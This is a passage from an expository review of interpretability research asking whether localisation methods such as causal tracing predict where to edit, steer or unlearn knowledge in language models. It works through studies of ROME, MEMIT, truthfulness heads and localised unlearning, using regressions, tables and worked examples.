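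Layer 3, the localised layer, beats the random average despite a correlation of zero, but only because layer 4 lowers that average. Layers 1 and 2 are both better than layer 3, so half of all random choices would beat the localisation. Conversely, a localisation could rank 30 layers almost perfectly and still put a poor one at the top.

A correlation over four layers is also weak evidence. Four layers have only 24 possible orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance once in 24 tries. Adding layers helps less than it seems to, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores. Any two smooth curves that peak near the middle of the network will correlate strongly, even if they peak for different reasons. Repeating the test on other models and behaviours is more informative.

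### Average profiles and individual examples

A rank correlation between layers' average localisation scores and average intervention success tests whether interventions generally work better at layers with higher scores. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared a causal tracing profile for facts with the success of editing every run of four adjacent layers. The models generate text by filling in masked tokens over several passes. The correlation was .98 in LLaDA and .33 in Dream.

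Two other localisation methods, one using gradients and one switching off MLP outputs, agreed with tracing in both models, with correlations from .90 to .98. So agreement between localisation methods doesn't show that any of them predicts where to edit. Dream's tracing scores correlated weakly with editing success because edits worked across a broad range of layers, while the scores fell after the early-to-middle ones. Its regret may still have been small, because the sweep chose layers 4 to 7, roughly the region that tracing had identified.

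It is a separate claim that, for a given example, a stronger localisation score at a layer means a better result there. Suppose that two prompts have these invented scores:

| Prompt | Localisation, layer 5 | Localisation, layer 20 | Result, layer 5 | Result, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .8 | .2 | .90 | .60 |
| B | .3 | .5 | .90 | .60 |
| Average | .55 | .35 | .90 | .60 |

Layer 5 is better on both averages. But an engineer who used localisation to pick a layer for each prompt would intervene at layer 20 for prompt B and get .60 instead of .90. Averages can also hide a good match. If localisation picked out layer 5 for half the prompts and layer 20 for the other half, and intervention worked best at those layers, the average profiles could be flat even though localisation predicted the best layer for every prompt.

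To separate the claims, an experimenter can fit two regressions. With $s_{i\ell}$ for the result on example $i$ at layer $\ell$ and $t_{i\ell}$ for the localisation score, they are

$$s_{i\ell} = a_\ell + \varepsilon_{i\ell} \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{i\ell} = a_\ell + b_\ell\, t_{i\ell} + \varepsilon_{i\ell}.$$

Both regressions treat the layer as a category, so each layer has its own average $a_\ell$ and the averages can follow any pattern. The second regression also lets the result depend on the example's localisation score. $R^2$ is the share of the variance a regression explains, so the gain in $R^2$ from the first regression to the second is the extra share that the localisation score explains once the layer is known. In the table above, the gain is zero.

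Hase and colleagues used this design on 652 facts, with edits at nine layers of GPT-J, and found that adding causal tracing as a predictor raised $R^2$ for edit success by at most 0.032 in any version of the task. Because an extra predictor can never lower $R^2$ on the data used to fit the regression, they also used an F-test to check whether each gain was larger than chance would produce. With so many observations, a gain can pass that test and still be too small to matter.

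Even a large gain may only mean that the localisation score predicts which facts are easy to edit, not which layer to edit. This would happen if some facts were easy to edit at every layer and also had high tracing scores at every layer. Adding a separate term for each example to both regressions would remove this effect.

Choosing a layer for each example, rather than one fixed layer, can make steering much more effective. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) steered two chat models at every layer on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with the strength of the steering vector. Compared with the best fixed layer, using the best layer for each question made this slope 55% steeper on average in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% steeper in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers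 away from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen. These gains are an upper limit, since the best layer for each question is known only after trying them all. Still, they show that a fixed layer with zero regret on the average score can have considerable regret on individual prompts.

### Ceilings and side effects

If the intervention works at almost every layer, no localisation can look useful or harmful. In the four-layer example, a stronger intervention might raise the scores to .99, .99, .98 and .85. The regret of the localised layer would then fall from .15 to .01, although the localisation had not improved.

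Some of Hase and colleagues' results come close to this ceiling. One editing method they tested, ROME, changes one MLP matrix to replace a fact. Their main score was the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so choosing any of the others could lower the average score by only a few points. A ceiling can't explain their whole result, because tracing also added little predictive value when they scored the edits on paraphrased prompts, where results varied much more from fact to fact. An experimenter can avoid most of the problem by using a weaker intervention or a harder test, or by comparing the smallest strength that achieves a set result at each layer.

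Side effects can change which layer is best. Suppose the interventions in the four-layer example also lower accuracy on unrelated tasks by .15, .25, .02 and .05. Subtracting these losses leaves net scores of .75, .70, .78 and .35. Although the localisation is unchanged, the localised layer is now the best of the four, the default at layer 2 has a regret of .08, and the rank correlation rises from 0 to .4.

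Hase and colleagues saw a milder shift of this kind. Editing one fact can disturb other things the model says about the same subject. For example, changing an island's location can make the model describe the island as a university campus. Edits to later layers generally caused less of this disturbance, whereas edits to earlier layers did better on most of their other measures. Including the disturbance in the overall score reduced the differences between layers and moved the best region towards the middle.

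The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance how much each side effect counts. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) subtract damage to closely related knowledge and damage to general abilities from the intended change, giving all three equal weight. Another engineer might reasonably weight them differently and choose another layer. Jing, Tian and colleagues also found that a weak trial dose forecasts later effects much better than static localisation does.

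Jing and colleagues also steered along random directions to measure how often steering would appear to succeed by chance. At one layer of a small Qwen model, their best learned direction had the intended effect at one or more strengths in 13.1% of cases, compared with 9.5% for a random direction. Without that control, nearly three-quarters of the learned direction's success rate could have been mistaken for evidence about that direction.

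### Whether a successful edit confirms a localisation

Researchers often localise a behaviour, edit the model at that location, and take the resulting change as confirmation that the location was right. Hase and colleagues found this pattern in many earlier studies. They point out that this doesn't show whether the location is necessary, or whether editing elsewhere would have worked just as well.

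A successful edit is stronger evidence for a localisation when edits elsewhere succeed less often. Suppose a researcher is 50% confident that a localisation is right, and that an edit at the right location succeeds 95% of the time. A success raises her confidence to about 90% if edits elsewhere succeed 10% of the time, but only to about 51% if they succeed 90% of the time.

A failed edit is also ambiguous. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, argues that an edit tests both the localisation and how the rest of the network responds. In the models it covers, several layers write the sign along the same direction, so if an edit misses some of these layers, they can compensate for it. Subtracting this direction changed the answers of four models but had almost no effect on Phi, where some layers amplify a sign that the model has already selected.

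In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) directly tested whether successful edits are evidence for localisation. They started from Li and colleagues' method for making a model more truthful, using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads in 32 layers, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote, they added to each selected head the difference between its average activations on true and false answers. Judge models rated the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main score was the product of the two ratings, so a model could not do well just by declining to answer.

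Editing the 16 selected heads worked much better than editing any of 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. But the difference may come partly from the vectors, because the same activations were used to select the heads and to compute the vectors. At a head with a poor probe, the vector might be mostly noise, so the edit could fail even if the head was a good place to intervene.

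To remove this confound, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location. They used IPO, a method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For a question $x_i$ with a true answer $y_i^+$ and a false answer $y_i^-$, it minimises

$$\sum_i \left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^-\mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2,$$

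where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_\phi$ are the probabilities before and after training. The training widens the gap between the true and false answers until it reaches a target set by $\tau$. Wang and Veitch trained rank-1 LoRA updates on the matrices that carry the heads' outputs into the residual stream. Doing this in every layer gave a nearly perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness, which they took as the best achievable result.

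They then restricted the update to chosen heads. If $o$ is the combined output of all the heads in a layer and $W_h$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head $h$, the edited stream is

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + \langle a, o\rangle \sum_h W_h b_h.$$

Training finds the vectors $a$ and $b_h$. Each $b_h$ works like a steering vector for one head, and $\langle a, o\rangle$ sets its strength for the current token. Setting $b_h$ to zero for all heads except the chosen ones limits the edit to those heads.

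With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training every layer, but so did many of the same random sets that had performed badly before. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched training every layer, and none of those five had an accurate probe. They conclude that an edit's success, by itself, is little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour.

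That conclusion is convincing, but the edits are less local than they appear. The vector $b_h$ is restricted to the chosen heads, but $a$ is not, so the strength of the edit can depend on every head in the layer. An edit at a single head could therefore use information about truthfulness from the other 31. The result shows that many heads are good places to write a correction, but it is weaker evidence about which heads contain the information needed to make it.

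The result also doesn't show that truthfulness has no location. Wang and Veitch didn't remove the selected heads to test whether they are necessary, which they regard as the minimum requirement for claiming, for example, that truthfulness can be monitored from a few heads. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes. Of the 24 single heads, 19 fell short of the best result, so location still mattered when the edit was small. The experiment compares heads rather than layers and covers one behaviour in one model.

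For an engineer, the comparison under the simple edit may be as relevant as the one under the optimal edit. Wang and Veitch treat the selected heads' advantage under the simple edit as an artefact of a poor intervention. But if she plans to use the simple edit, the probes did help her find better heads than a random choice would have. If she had enough data and compute to train an optimal edit, she could have skipped the localisation.

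## Editing facts: causal tracing against edit success

Facts are convenient for testing whether localisation shows where to edit. A fact such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle" has a subject, a relation and an answer, so an experimenter can state exactly what an edit should change and check whether it did. In 2022, two papers used causal tracing to find the layers involved in recalling facts, then edited those layers with great success. A year later, Hase and colleagues tested whether the facts that traced most strongly to a layer were also the easiest to edit there.

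### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It is activation patching within a single model, with a damaged prompt in place of a second checkpoint. The experimenter runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the experimenter saves its activations. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of .923.
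2. In the corrupted run, she adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens. The probability of "Seattle" falls to .001.
3. In the restored run, she keeps the noise but overwrites the activation at one token and layer with the clean one. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

The tracing effect at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ is the probability that the restoration brings back:

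$$\mathrm{TE}_{t,\ell} = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r).$$

Here $o$ is the right answer, $r$ is the relation, $s_{\text{noise}}$ is the noised subject and $v_{t,\ell}$ is the clean activation. The fractional tracing effect is the tracing effect divided by the probability lost to the noise. It works like the recovery score for patches between checkpoints. If restoring one site raised the probability of "Seattle" from .001 to .40, the fractional effect would be .399/.922, or .43.

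Restoring a single layer's MLP output usually has too little effect to bring the answer back. Experimenters therefore restore a window of five or ten adjacent layers and assign the result to the middle one, so a score for "layer 15" can include the effect of layers several places above and below it.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The last layers also had a strong effect at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model predicts the answer there.

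In a further test, they restored the clean state at a low layer but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The low layers then lost most of their effect, but higher layers did not. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt.

### ROME's edit to one matrix

To test this account, Meng and colleagues designed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which replaces one fact by changing one matrix. An MLP first expands its input into a long vector $k$, then multiplies $k$ by a second matrix $W$, the down-projection, to produce its output. ROME treats $W$ as a memory in which $k$ is a key that identifies the subject and $Wk$ is the value retrieved for that subject.

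Suppose the new answer is "Paris". ROME computes the key $k_*$ by averaging the vector at the last subject token over several texts that end in "Space Needle". It then uses gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing the model's idea of what the Space Needle is. Finally, it changes $W$ so that the key produces the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

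The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia, describes which keys tend to occur in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$. If $C$ were the identity matrix and $k_*$ had length 1, the output for a subject whose key had a dot product of 0.1 with $k_*$ would change by a tenth as much as the output for $k_*$, and the output for a subject whose key had a dot product of zero would not change. The update is the outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one.

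This calculation does not use tracing results. The engineer has to choose the layer first, and ROME then computes an update for whichever layer she chose.

### From a tracing profile to a choice of layer

Meng and colleagues tested ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL and at several token positions, using CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each pair a true fact with a false replacement. Edits worked best at the last subject token, as tracing had suggested. Edits in the middle layers carried over best to paraphrased prompts, peaking at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

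In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe MEMIT, a follow-up method that edits thousands of facts at once. They traced facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and chose to edit the MLPs in layers 3 to 8, where disabling the MLPs made a large difference to the tracing effect. MEMIT finds the change needed in the residual stream at the top of this range and divides it among the six layers. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the same edits one after another.

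The case for early-to-middle layers thus rested on two averages, one for tracing and one for editing, that peaked in roughly the same part of the network. Hase and colleagues traced facts in GPT-J one at a time and found that the tracing effects for many of them peaked outside layers 4 to 9 (apparently the same six layers, counted from 1). Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. ROME and MEMIT could still change these facts by editing the usual layers.

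### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that each case had knowledge to find. They used ROME to edit each fact at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Layer 6 is ROME's default in GPT-J, based on average tracing results.

For each fact and layer, they recorded the fractional tracing effect with a window of five layers, taking the largest value at any token. They measured the edit by its rewrite score,

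$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{new}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}.$$

An edit that raises the new answer's probability from .02 to .99 scores .97/.98, or .99.

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 tended to have slightly lower rewrite scores there, with a correlation of −0.13. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, that correlation should be positive. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

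The researchers then used regression to predict the rewrite score across all the layers. The choice of layer alone gave an $R^2$ of .947, the tracing effect alone gave .016, and the two together gave .948. The tracing effect therefore added almost nothing to the prediction once the layer was known.

Other versions of the experiment gave the same result. Hase and colleagues repeated it with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset of facts, a tracing window of ten layers, and tracing effects from the last subject token only. They also replaced tracing with a method that sets activations to zero. In case most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of the fact, they tested 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still added only .002 to $R^2$.

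### Five editing problems and four methods

Tracing and ROME differ in several ways that might hide a connection between tracing results and edit success. Tracing uses a noised subject and measures the probability of the true answer, while ROME uses the ordinary prompt and raises the probability of a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four more editing problems, some of them closer to what tracing does. The table illustrates all five with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Its last two columns cover four editing methods.

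| Problem | Goal of the edit | $R^2$ from layer alone | Largest gain from adding tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | .677 to .947 | .002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noised | .067 to .751 | .015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | .643 to .925 | .003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | .383 to .905 | .011 |
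| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the subject is noised | .345 to .697 | .032 |

The four editing methods are ROME, a version of MEMIT that spreads one edit over five layers, and fine-tuning at either one layer or five adjacent layers, with a limit on how far each weight can move. The five-layer methods can change exactly the layers that tracing restores, but this did not improve the match between tracing results and edit success.

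Fact Forcing was the only problem with a clear positive relation between tracing effects and edit success, and only when the researchers used fine-tuning. Tracing added .027 to $R^2$ when they fine-tuned one layer and .032 when they fine-tuned five, compared with .003 for ROME and .009 for MEMIT. Fact Forcing has little practical use, because models don't need to answer correctly about a noised subject, but it has the same input, target and objective as tracing. Hase and colleagues attribute the relation to the noised input. In the other problems, the choice of target and whether the edit raised or lowered a probability made little difference.

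Fact Forcing matches the input, target and objective of tracing, but the two experiments still measure different things. Tracing restores an activation computed from the clean prompt, so it can only bring back information that was already at that site. An edit can write any value that the optimiser finds. If the clean state at layer 20 contains nothing about Spain, restoring it will not help, but an edit at layer 20 can still add "Spain".

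The researchers tuned each method's settings at layer 6 and used them at every layer. Those settings may not suit other layers, which may have exaggerated the differences between layers, especially for fine-tuning. But because the tuning favoured layer 6, it can't explain why ROME worked so well at other layers.

### How much of the result depends on the last layer

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except layer 28, the last one. That layer may account for much of the $R^2$ of .947, which should be checked before treating the figure as evidence that choosing the right layer is very important.

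Hase and colleagues' error figures make this possible. The regression on layer alone had a root-mean-square error of .073, which implies that the total variance of the rewrite scores was

$$\frac{.073^2}{1 - .947} \approx .10.$$

The averages at the other eight layers all lay between .96 and 1, so differences among them can contribute at most about .0004 to the variance, less than half a per cent of the total. Nearly all of the .947 comes from the difference between the last layer and the others. For that difference to be large enough, the average score at the last layer must have been close to zero.

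An edit at the last layer would fail because ROME writes the new answer at the last subject token and relies on attention in a later layer to carry it to the end of the prompt. There is no attention after the last layer, so the new answer can't reach the output unless the prompt ends with the subject. The failure results from how ROME works and gives no information about where GPT-J stores facts.

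The layer-only result is therefore much less informative than it looks. Average tracing results led to a good choice, layer 6, which scored 99%, but almost any other tested layer would have done nearly as well.

The negative result about tracing doesn't depend on the last layer. The correlation of −0.13 comes from layer 6 alone. In the regression, layer choice left .053 of the variance unexplained, and tracing explained only .001 of the variance, or about 2% of that remainder. In Fact Forcing, tracing explained about 9% of the variance that layer choice left over, which is a real but weak relation.

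Other measures of success are further from the ceiling. The paraphrase score measures whether the new answer also appears when the wording changes, and the neighbourhood score measures whether answers about similar subjects stay the same. The overall score is the average of these two and the rewrite score. For ROME on Error Injection, the $R^2$ values were:

| Score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
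|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | .947 | .016 | .948 |
| Paraphrase | .279 | .001 | .303 |
| Neighbourhood | .011 | .003 | .015 |
| Overall | .620 | .003 | .629 |

Layer choice explains much less of the paraphrase score and almost none of the neighbourhood score. It explains .620 of the overall score, partly because that score includes the rewrite score and so reflects the failure at the last layer. Adding tracing increases the share explained by at most .024, for the paraphrase score. The relation between tracing and the overall score was slightly negative at most layers, so a fact that traced strongly to a layer was, if anything, slightly harder to edit there.

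### Why edits work away from the traced layers

Hase and colleagues' override explanation relies on the residual stream being a running sum. Even if layers 4 to 9 supply "Seattle" and layer 17 contributes nothing to the fact, an edit at layer 17 can add enough to put "Paris" ahead. ROME searches for an output that makes the new answer likely, so it tends to find a change that is large enough. An edit below layer 4 can also work, because it changes the input to layers 4 to 9.

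They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing might identify a suitable range of layers but not the best layer within it. The new evidence goes further, since ROME also reached high rewrite scores at layers 1, 21 and 25 of GPT-J, well outside the middle range.

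The explanation is still a hypothesis. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, so it should matter where a fact enters the stream. They cite a study of BERT, an older language model, as showing that arbitrarily swapping layers badly damages a network. Meng and colleagues cite the same study as showing that layers can change places with little effect. Both could be right if only large rearrangements do damage. An edit should then be movable to a nearby layer but not to a distant one.

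Hase and colleagues distinguish where the model's activations carry a fact during a run, which tracing shows, from where changing the weights works best, which an editing sweep shows. They don't conclude that tracing is useless. It drew attention to the MLPs and to the last subject token, and on average edits work better at that token than at others.

Park and Jo found further support for editing at the last subject token in models that generate text by filling in masks. Edits were most successful there, nearly as successful at the first subject token, and much less successful after the subject. The size of the tracing effect was less informative about edit success. In LLaMA-3-8B, restoring the best site recovered between 65% and 86% of the lost probability, depending on how confident the model was in the fact. In LLaDA, a mask-filling model of similar size, it recovered only 17% to 31%,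 but edits with one-token answers worked about equally well in both kinds of model.

### Choosing edit layers in newer models

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested causal tracing as a practical way to choose which layer to edit. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B on five datasets, using a revised version of ROME for the main comparison. They measured rewrite accuracy, the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly.

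The first comparison was between the best layer for each fact and the best single layer for the whole dataset. Editing at that single layer scored at least .94 in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing a layer for each fact could therefore improve the score only a little, however good the localisation.

The two exceptions were GPT-2 XL and Gemma on WikiBio, a dataset with long prompts. On this harder test, the layer chosen by tracing was clearly a poor one:

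| Layer used on WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best for each fact | .890 | .930 |
| Best single layer | .826 | .854 |
| Chosen by tracing | .689 | .682 |

The traced layer's regret against the best single layer was .14 in GPT-2 XL and .17 in Gemma. In both models, sweeping the layers on about 30 separate examples found a layer that matched the best single layer. So the regret on CounterFact may be small more because the test is easy than because the traced layer is a good choice.

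Datta and colleagues report that editing still worked better at layers chosen by tracing than at randomly chosen ones. Their own method, which scores a layer by how closely the loss gradients for the old and new answers align there, usually did better than tracing. On GPT-2 XL, it had the higher overall score in 11 of 12 combinations of editing method and dataset, though the average improvement was only about 2%. On another dataset, WikiRecent, tracing was very slightly ahead in LLaMA2 and slightly behind in the other two models.

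Tracing's slowness is a stronger argument against it. The gradient method was roughly 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, whereas tracing sometimes took about as long as trying them all. In those cases, an engineer would do better to try every layer, which measures what she wants to know.

She would also have to decide what counts as success. In Gemma, on a set of question-answering facts, editing layer 18 worked best on the edited prompt, layer 40 on paraphrases, and layer 11 for leaving unrelated answers unchanged. In GPT-2 XL, editing the last layer best preserved other answers on all five datasets, as expected if an edit there changes very little.

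Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes three prompts about the location of the Eiffel Tower that traced to layers 16, 12 and 20. Two prompts about the Space Needle traced to layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but an engineer choosing one layer to edit would get a different answer from each wording. This instability may help explain why tracing predicts paraphrase scores so poorly. It is less likely to explain the rewrite results, because Hase and colleagues traced and edited each fact with the same prompt.

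Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) applies it to base and instruction-tuned versions of three models and edits the adjacent layers with the largest total effect. In Qwen3, instruction tuning moved the tracing peak from layer 8 to layer 14, so a profile from the base model may not suit its fine-tuned version. Only an editing sweep on both versions could show whether the best layer for an edit moves too. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) includes such a sweep for one model, Gemma-2-2B. Its tracing profile pointed to layers 3 to 10, and it compares MEMIT edits in eight candidate ranges on the same 1,000 CounterFact records.

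### From pretrained facts to fine-tuned behaviour

Hase and colleagues tested two older models on short English prompts with brief answers, and they warn that results could differ for larger models, other kinds of knowledge and other editing methods. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) also leaves open whether the layers found for factual recall reflect a general principle or something specific to facts. For knowledge in the form of rules, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether editing one layer or a small block is enough, though it still uses tracing to design its edits.

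Causal tracing requires a subject to scramble. A pretrained fact has one, but a behaviour learned in fine-tuning, such as a tendency to flatter or refuse, usually has no single phrase that plays this role. The experimenter would have to corrupt something else or patch between checkpoints.

The second difference is that an engineer with both checkpoints can undo a change as well as override it. ROME can write a new answer at a layer that never held the old one, but restoring a layer's original weights only removes what fine-tuning did to that layer, and has no effect if fine-tuning left the layer unchanged. Hase and colleagues tested only edits that write new values into the weights. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt that localisation shows where to write something new, but it is much weaker evidence about which layers to restore.

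## Removing knowledge: does localisation help unlearning?

Editing a fact gives the model a new answer, but the old one may remain in the network. Unlearning is harder because it aims to remove the effect of particular training data, such as a person's phone number, while leaving the model's other knowledge intact. Lowering the probability of one answer to one prompt, as in Hase and colleagues' Fact Erasure problem, does not achieve this.

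The ideal result of unlearning would be a model retrained without the unwanted data, but retraining a large model takes too much compute. Researchers instead train the existing model further on a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and usually a retain set, which contains knowledge to keep. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) gives four requirements for success. Answers to the forget prompts must change, the change must carry over to paraphrases, answers on the retain set must stay similar, and the procedure must take less compute than retraining.

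Localised unlearning restricts this training to a chosen region $S$ of the weights. If $u$ is the step that the optimiser would normally take and $\eta$ is the step size, the update becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, P_S u,$$

where $P_S$ sets the step to zero outside $S$. This could help in two ways. It might protect retained knowledge, because most weights stay frozen, and it might remove the unwanted knowledge more thoroughly, because training has to change the weights that hold it.

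### Suppressing an answer and removing the knowledge

A model can stop giving an answer and still have the information. Suppose its early layers write "basketball" into the residual stream when they process an athlete's name, and its later layers turn that signal into the next word. Training that disables the later step will make the model fail to complete the prompt "plays the sport of". But a multiple-choice question might still elicit the answer through other late components, and a little more training might repair the disabled ones.

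A thorough test of unlearning includes paraphrases, other answer formats and relearning. In a relearning test, the experimenter retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on the rest. If the facts are independent of one another, any recovery on the facts it wasn't retrained on must come from information that was still in the weights.

Unlearning methods often seem to suppress knowledge without removing it. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified parameter vectors that encode particular concepts. They found that existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model ran. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

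*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that models on the path from the original weights to the unlearned ones first stop reproducing the forgotten text word for word. Deeper measures of forgetting improve only later, after the weights pass some threshold.

Suppression may also explain why gradient size is a poor guide to where to unlearn. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports that the final layers had large gradients, but training only the last two layers gave poor unlearning.

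### Training the layers that look a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that localisation can help. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, they compared two kinds of localisation in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The first, which they call output tracing, ranks components by their effect on the final answer. It includes causal tracing and attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. The second looks for the MLP layers that perform fact lookup, which add information about the subject to the residual stream before other components extract the answer.

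To find the lookup layers for a set of 1,567 basketball, baseball and football players, Guo, Syed and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict the athlete's sport. They chose the layers where the probe's accuracy rose fastest, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. This kind of probe can't be used for CounterFact because its answers don't fall into a few categories. For that dataset, they first identified the components that write the answer directly to the output. They then patched the paths from each MLP to those components and chose the MLPs whose paths had the largest effect.

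Lookup layers should be a better target than extraction components because different prompts can share them. If an early MLP never writes "basketball" into the residual stream, no later component can extract it, whatever the question format. Output tracing tends to give higher scores to the extraction components, which most directly affect the answer to the traced prompt. In Gemma-7B, both output-tracing methods scored later MLPs above the lookup layers, but in Gemma-2-9B, causal tracing identified some of the lookup layers.

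The researchers then fine-tuned only the chosen components, with extra loss terms to preserve other facts and general language ability. One task was to make the model forget that any basketball player plays basketball. The table's first two columns show accuracy on those players, where lower is better.

| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
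| Attribution patching | .000 | .767 | 1.000 | .602 |
| Causal tracing | .201 | .849 | .998 | .611 |
| Fact-lookup MLPs | .002 | .110 | .995 | .613 |
| Random components | .952 | .822 | .980 | .612 |
| All MLPs | .000 | .279 | .994 | .606 |
| All weights | .000 | .196 | .985 | .595 |

The attribution-patching row shows a clear case of suppression, because the model never gave the forgotten answer to the original prompt but chose it in 77% of multiple-choice questions. Fact lookup did far better, but it beat training all the weights by a much smaller margin. The random components are a weak baseline because training them hardly removed the answer even on the original prompt. Their learning rate was also tuned for causal tracing.

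This task is a poor test of removal, though. With four sports to choose from, a model with no information about the athletes would be right about 25% of the time, so a score of 11% suggests that the model was avoiding the correct answer. None of the retained athletes play basketball, so the model could have done well on both groups by learning never to choose basketball, without losing any information about individual players.

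A second task avoids this problem. Guo, Syed and colleagues chose 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the models to give a wrong sport for each, so every sport remained the right answer for many other athletes. All the localisation methods did about equally well on the original prompt. On multiple-choice questions, editing the fact-lookup layers produced the new answer most often, beating the other methods by more than 40%. Editing these layers also gave the best multiple-choice results on CounterFact.

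In the relearning test, which used the same task, the edited models were retrained on the true sports of half the edited athletes. Models edited with causal tracing then recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information about the other half, compared with about 20% for fact lookup. However, training all the weights, all the MLPs or random components was competitive with fact lookup. The test is therefore good evidence against output tracing, but only weak evidence that choosing the lookup layers is better than not localising at all. On CounterFact, models recovered no more than 7% with any method, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

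Guo, Syed and colleagues also trained probes on the retained athletes and applied them to the edited ones. After output-tracing edits, the early layers still represented the true sport almost perfectly, and after fact-lookup edits they represented it least. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the multiple-choice results are more convincing because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers, so the probe results are not independent evidence.

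### A planted location that gave no advantage

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They worked with smaller units than layers. In the notation used for ROME, an MLP's output is

$$Wk = \sum_i k_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W$. They call each $v_i$ a value vector and treat these vectors as the places where a model stores facts.

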